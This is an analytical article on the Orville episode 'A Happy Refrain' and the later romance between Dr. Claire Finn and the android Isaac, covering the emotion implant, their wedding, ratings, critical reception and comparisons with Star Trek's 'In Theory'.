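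Isaac's act adds to the evidence that his attachment governs what he does, but the episode leaves open whether that attachment causes him pain. The hostility of the crew, and of a boy he had helped to raise, had become a reason for him to stop existing. It would not have been a reason for an observer who wanted only to complete a study. Still, the act may not have come from despair. Jackson, who sees Isaac as a creature of logic, told Looper that he was not bringing emotion to the episode, though he was glad if Isaac evoked it in other people. On this reading, Isaac may have concluded that the ship would be better off without him, which does not require grief.

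Claire and Isaac begin to repair their relationship in the next episode, "Shadow Realms". By "From Unknown Graves", the seventh, they are dating again.

### The emotion implant

"From Unknown Graves" finally shows the Kaylon's side. In flashbacks, a Builder family buys a household robot called K-1, who begins to ask questions and resist orders. The manufacturer's chief executive cares more about his profits than about signs of awareness in the product. The company issues an upgrade that lets the robots feel pain and gives their owners a remote control to inflict it. The children of the house use it on K-1 for fun, repeatedly making him collapse. One night K-1 kills the parents in their bed and then the children. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek notes that the same actor, Graham Hamilton, plays K-1 and Primary, which implies that K-1 became Primary, the leader whom Isaac kills.

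This history helps explain a line in "Identity". Primary, the Kaylon leader, tells Isaac that facts about slavery are not enough and that he had to have been there. A commenter at The A.V. Club found this bizarre coming from the head of a race of unfeeling robots. But if Primary was K-1, he had felt pain, which Isaac had not. The older Kaylon have experienced at least this one feeling, which their makers found useful.

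In the present, the crew meet Timmis, a Kaylon to whom the scientist Villka has given a full range of emotions, including remorse for the war. Isaac has the same procedure, but accounts differ about whose idea it is. According to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek, Isaac goes to Villka after realising at a dinner that he cannot meet Claire's emotional needs. According to Persons, Claire convinces him. He does it for her sake in both accounts, but in the first he sets out to give her something she lacks, while in the second he does what she asks.

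Isaac then leaves a red dress at Claire's door with an invitation to dinner. She finds him in the simulator in his human form, smiling and close to tears. He tells her that he feels her absence and that he loves her. Halfway through their dance, his emotions switch off, and he calmly begins to describe the malfunction. Jackson told Looper that he played the roughly six-minute scene as the same Isaac experiencing love, fear, loneliness and shame for the first time, like a child who had taken ecstasy.

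Villka explains that the Builders made Timmis with the pathways that emotions need, whereas other machines built Isaac. She could rebuild Isaac's mind on the older pattern and make his emotions permanent, but this would erase all his memories. Isaac agrees to it for Claire's sake. Claire refuses because she would rather Isaac remember her than feel emotions.

The scene comes closest to settling whether Isaac has felt emotion. In his ordinary state he apparently does not, since otherwise the implant would have added little and he would have lost little when it failed. This counts against viewers who thought he had been hiding feelings since the banana. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek took the declaration as proof that he did love Claire all along, even if he could not feel it. That goes a little too far, since the implant may have produced the love along with his other emotions. But the implant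 did not have to make him love Claire in particular. Once Isaac could feel, he immediately loved the person his mind had already adapted to, which suggests that the attachment came first and the implant let him feel it.

I think Isaac's willingness to lose his memories is stronger evidence of love than anything he says while the implant works. He makes the offer after the emotions have gone, so a rush of feeling can't explain it. When he first apologised to Claire, he talked about how much better he did with her, but now he offers to give up everything he has learned, including all he knows of her, so that she can have a partner who feels. One can still see this as Isaac solving a problem, which he likes to do, but the problem is Claire's, and his solution would erase nearly everything that makes him who he is.

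Claire's choice fits Penny Johnson Jerald's view that Claire fell in love with Isaac's truthfulness rather than emotion. Jerald told TV Fanatic that this honesty does not replace affection but satisfies some of the same need. Her view fits "Identity" poorly, because Isaac spent weeks as Claire's partner while concealing why the Kaylon had sent him. Perhaps Claire could trust his honesty by 2022 because he no longer reported to the Kaylon.

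### The wedding

Claire and Isaac marry in "Future Unknown", the season finale, which was released on August 4, 2022. Bortus and his husband renew their vows, which prompts Isaac to propose. Claire thinks it over and accepts. Grayson is maid of honour, and Bortus wins the role of best man over Malloy. The Kaylon also attend. They had made peace with the Union after Burke sacrificed herself to destroy a weapon that could have wiped out the Kaylon. Jackson saw the wedding as the end of a major arc for Isaac, who had started the season as an outcast and now had both the crew and his own people present.

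Isaac gets the idea of marriage from watching someone else's ceremony, much as he once got the idea for a cake from someone else's anecdote. Jackson also said that Isaac wants to investigate marriage and adopted fatherhood, so Isaac is still doing research. But his first romance with Claire ended when he had enough data. He now promises, without the implant, to look after her sons and all their descendants, so even if he is still studying the family, his commitment to them has no planned end.

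Their married life remains unknown because, by September 2026, Hulu had neither officially cancelled the series nor confirmed a fourth season. That month, Walton (2026) reported in *New The Orville Rumor Has Sci-Fi Fans on High Alert* an unverified prop order for an October shoot.

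## How critics received the episode

"A Happy Refrain" drew 3.11 million viewers in the United States. Only three episodes of the season drew more, including the premiere, with 5.68 million. The previous episode, "All the World Is Birthday Cake", had 3.18 million, and the next, "Deflectors", had 3.07 million. *The Orville* was never among the biggest shows of its evening. TVLine's *Ratings* listed *The Big Bang Theory* at 13.5 million on CBS the night "A Happy Refrain" aired. Showbuzz Daily reported that the episode held steady at 0.7 percent of adults aged 18 to 49, the group advertisers pay most to reach.

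These numbers are weak evidence of whether people enjoyed the episode, since viewers decide to watch before seeing it. The audience for "Deflectors" is a slightly better test, because anyone put off by the romance could have stayed away, and the total hardly changed. Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 2* page showed a viewer score of 92 percent in June 2026, from more than 2,500 ratings, but that score covers all fourteen episodes.

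Reviewers' scores for "A Happy Refrain" varied widely. Alasdair Stuart gave the episode ten out of ten at Sci-Fi Bulletin, while Ryan Britt gave it one star out of five at Den of Geek. Most scores fell between these. Jammer's Reviews, a site best known for its *Star Trek* reviews, gave it two and a half stars out of four, half a star more than the previous episode and half a star less than the next one.

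### Praise for a small story

Critics who liked the episode agreed most about Penny Johnson Jerald, who plays Claire. Nick Wanserski, who gave the episode a B at The A.V. Club, thought her vulnerability and thoughtfulness saved a storyline that "could easily be a dumb joke". He particularly liked the scene in which Claire confides in Grayson, because it has a casual naturalism that the show aims for but is usually too stiff to achieve. Stuart admired how Jerald balances Claire's rational training against her feelings. The Spool welcomed a science fiction romance for a woman over 40, and Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek wished television would give middle-aged mothers a sex life more often.

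Stuart also thought the episode was smaller in scale than anything the series had done before, and arguably more successful. The Spool enjoyed an hour without laser beams or despotic aliens, though it called the plot a "relatively anemic rom-com". Set the Tape credited MacFarlane for giving his own character, the captain, a minor role. Some viewers were tired of small stories by then. One at MetaFilter asked the makers to focus less on relationships and provide some good science fiction, and another, who loved the episode, still complained about "Love Boat in Space".

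Scott Snowden, in his Space.com review, called "A Happy Refrain" the best episode since the season premiere and found the rain on the bridge amusing and moving. Stuart thought the episode showed its real strength in that scene. Wanserski was less enthusiastic, observing that everyone except Claire looks miserable, but he thought the couple had earned their ending.

### The charge of unoriginality

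Britt wrote that the episode assumes its audience has never watched or read a story about a human in love with a robot, and that "literally nothing" in it was original. He also said he could not take Isaac seriously because the character's design looks so much like a robot from an old magazine cover.

Britt's score is harsher than his review. He called the episode "fine, but wholly unoriginal", so he seems to have deducted most of the stars for unoriginality alone. That is a heavy penalty in a genre where, as a commenter at Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek pointed out, very few plots are new. Britt also claimed that only people who love Claire and Isaac could love the episode. The reviewer at SpoilerTV, who cared little for romances or for this couple, agreed that it was unoriginal but still admired it and gave it 7.5 out of ten.

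Britt listed many precedents, including *Battlestar Galactica*, *Westworld*, *Ex Machina*, *Blade Runner* and the *Star Wars* film *Solo*. Most of them show only that stories about humans and robots are common. He made a more specific case with "Liar!", Asimov's short story about a telepathic robot who knows everyone's secret desires. Britt took it as evidence that even Isaac's awkward knowledge of Claire's whole life was not new. But Asimov's robot uses what he knows to tell people comforting lies, whereas Isaac reads a file on Claire, bores her on their date and then erases the file. "Liar!" is a better precedent for the scene on the sofa, where Isaac puts on an act to spare Claire's feelings.

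The closest precedent is "In Theory", a 1991 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which Data dates a crewmate. Britt alluded to it without giving the title. In a favourable review, Snowden called the plot original after comparing it with two other episodes about Data, including "Data's Day". The Spool, also favourable, described "In Theory" but called it "Data's Day".

### "In Theory" and the comparison with Data

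Ronald D. Moore and Joe Menosky wrote the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "In Theory", and Menosky later wrote an episode for the same season of *The Orville* as "A Happy Refrain". Data's girlfriend in "In Theory" is Lieutenant Jenna D'Sora (Michele Scarabelli), who appears in no other episode. Den of Geek's *Revisiting Star Trek TNG* describes the opening, in which the two modify a torpedo to survey a nebula while she talks about a recent break-up and Data listens. He already knows why she and the man parted, and she relies on him to stop her going back. According to Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* (2017), her father died when she was young, and she tends to choose unresponsive, emotionally unavailable men.

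Jenna approaches Data first. He writes himself a program for romance and keeps adjusting his behaviour to please her. She eventually realises she has left one unresponsive man for another and breaks up with Data, who deletes the program. A reader at Jammer's Reviews, who would put the episode in a personal top five, praised the last shot, in which Data blows out the candle and sits in the dark, as "utterly depressing".

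Britt is right that a woman starts both romances and the machine agrees out of curiosity, but the women have different reasons. Moore has said that he was thinking of the fan mail Leonard Nimoy received from women who believed that they alone could touch Spock's heart. In *The One Where Data Gets A Girlfriend*, written in 2026 for the thirty-fifth anniversary of Data and Jenna's episode, Britt concluded that Jenna doesn't really love Data and has projected her wishes onto him. Claire may be projecting too, but she has more evidence, having watched Isaac protect and teach her sons for over a year.

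In *A Happy Refrain* (2019), the fullest comparison of the two episodes, the blogger Dr. Heimlich stressed that Claire is a regular character and a working single parent, with more at stake than her own feelings. Britt observed that because Jenna is only a guest, viewers treat Data as the real person and her as the experiment. Viewers of *The Orville* know Claire at least as well as they know Isaac, so they sympathize with her when he treats her as an experiment.

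Data wants to become human, while Isaac, according to Bleeding Cool, is content to keep to his Kaylon ways. So Data's break-up is a setback in a years-long effort, whereas Isaac ends his romance because his study has succeeded. Dr. Heimlich thought Isaac was more callous and less aware than Data, roughly as Data might have been several years before his series began.

Isaac's coldness makes the reunion harder to believe, and Wanserski acknowledged that it was difficult to bring such a character into a romance organically. A viewer at MetaFilter argued that the ending would have worked with Data, who always seemed as if he might be feeling something he did not understand. However, a reunion with Data would not have been surprising.

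Data's and Isaac's stories differ most in what follows a deletion. Data deletes his romance program and, according to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek, everything returns to the status quo. After the break-up, Isaac tries to minimize Claire in his mind, makes the calculation error on the bridge, and eventually asks her to take him back, which Data never asks of Jenna. Musings considered this a real step beyond *Star Trek*, and it is the best answer to the charge that the episode is unoriginal.

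Data deletes a program he wrote for the occasion, which he should be able to do without affecting the rest of his mind, whereas Isaac tries to reduce the presence of a person whom the rest of his mind has come to rely on. The idea that a machine might miss someone in this way was not new. The same viewer at MetaFilter thought that MacFarlane had more or less copied Isaac's speech about missing Claire from Data's description of missing Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate. *The Orville* added consequences, in the form of Isaac's error and a relationship that continues into later episodes.

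Dr. Heimlich described most of these differences and thought they made the story worth retelling, but still liked "In Theory" a little better and gave "A Happy Refrain" a B+. This seems a sensible way to judge originality separately from quality. Britt, who gave "A Happy Refrain" one star, was much kinder to "In Theory" in 2026, when he found depth and a bittersweet truth in its simple story. He also remarked that if *The Next Generation* were made today, Data might have a human girlfriend for an entire season, a storyline very like the one *The Orville* had begun in "A Happy Refrain".

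### Complaints about the romance

Several reviewers found the courtship formulaic. Tom Chang complained at Bleeding Cool that Claire and Isaac each turn to their own sex for advice, Claire to Grayson and Keyali and Isaac to the men. The Spool called this division "a bit typical", but thought it neatly showed how much the crew care about the outcome. The division is less strict than Chang suggests, because Isaac gets the idea for the cake from Mercer and Grayson together.

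Wanserski disliked the echo of the old joke about men and sex, and called LaMarr's advice on ending the relationship questionable. The advice seems meant to look that way, since it fails within minutes. The boorish boyfriend Isaac plays is a stereotype, but he plays it so badly that the joke is mostly on the stereotype. Snowden thought the scene was probably the funniest in the episode. The timing of the break-up is harder to defend. Isaac could have completed his study after the concert or the cake, but MacFarlane had him complete it after the night with Claire.

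Marie Brownhill, writing as Unimatrix 47 in *The Lady, the Vacuum Cleaner, and the Mother of All Klingons*, also called the story formulaic but minded less. She recognised several thinly veiled references to "In Theory". She found some moments jarring because the relationship moves so fast, but forgave them because romantic comedies work like that. She thought the episode had no deep theme, but it amused her.

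The crew's interest in Claire's private life did not much bother reviewers. Wanserski thought it was dumb for Malloy and LaMarr to run to the bridge with the news, but found it adorable to watch. Carr approved of the gossip and even of the crew's ostracism of Isaac, because both bring everyone into the story.

Gary Varner had almost the opposite objection in *Should We Love or Hate an Intelligent Robot?* (Mind Matters, 2022). Looking back from the third season, he wrote that the doctor had been "dating a toaster" and that the whole crew had treated this as normal. Mind Matters belongs to a centre that promotes human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ in kind from machines and animals, so he was unlikely to approve of the couple. He is wrong about the crew, since Bortus and Mercer both have doubts about the relationship.

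Varner had a better point about the third season, which he accused of picking and choosing when to treat Isaac as human. "A Happy Refrain" does something similar. The crew believe that Isaac has no emotions, yet after the break-up they scold him as they would a man who had been deliberately heartless. That may be unfair to Isaac, but people would probably behave that way, and the scolding does get him to reconsider.

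One complaint concerned Isaac's human body. Brownhill was a little disappointed that bringing the couple together required "humanizing" him, and hoped that people would be past that by the time they could travel between galaxies. A viewer on MetaFilter objected more strongly, saying that Claire did not want Isaac's body and so swapped it for one she liked better, and compared this to making a partner always wear a mask. Another viewer replied that Isaac had made the swap himself because he guessed that she would like it, and called the result a little creepy but also romantic.

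Set the Tape considered Isaac's human form a lovely, thoughtful touch, although recaps credit the plan to one of his friends. *The Orville Season 2 Episode 6* (Critics w/o Credentials, 2019) treated it as one half of a compromise, in which Isaac changes his appearance and deletes what he knows, while Claire accepts that he is new to all this. The compromise is rather uneven, since Claire is asked only to be patient.

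Claire has feelings for Isaac before she sees him with a human face, so they do not depend on his new body, but her desire may, because she sleeps with him only after the change. One viewer who objected conceded that Isaac had chosen the human form the first time, but had expected Claire to ask for his real face the next time. Instead, in the last shot, he becomes human again as the simulator door closes.

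### Scholarship

Scholars have written very little about the episode. Brett considered the romance the one relationship behind the season's most dramatic events, but he discussed it in only part of a short review and did not mention "A Happy Refrain" by name. *Exploring The Orville* (Johnson and Berry, 2021) collects essays on the series by philosophers and other academics, but only one chapter, Mimi Marinucci's "Loving Isaac", is explicitly about the romance. The book came out in May 2021, a year before the emotion implant appeared on screen.

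Johnson (2021) outlined the questions that Marinucci takes up in an article for *Sci Phi Journal*. Isaac says he is not conscious, but he might be wrong about his own internal states. Or he might have a different type of consciousness from ours, much as bees could be said to have a different type of language because they dance to tell one another where to find nectar. The comparison makes the idea easier to understand but gives little reason to believe it, since anyone can check that a bee's dance works by following the other bees to the flowers. Johnson also asked whether Claire can truly love Isaac, a question most reviewers skipped because they took her side of the romance for granted.
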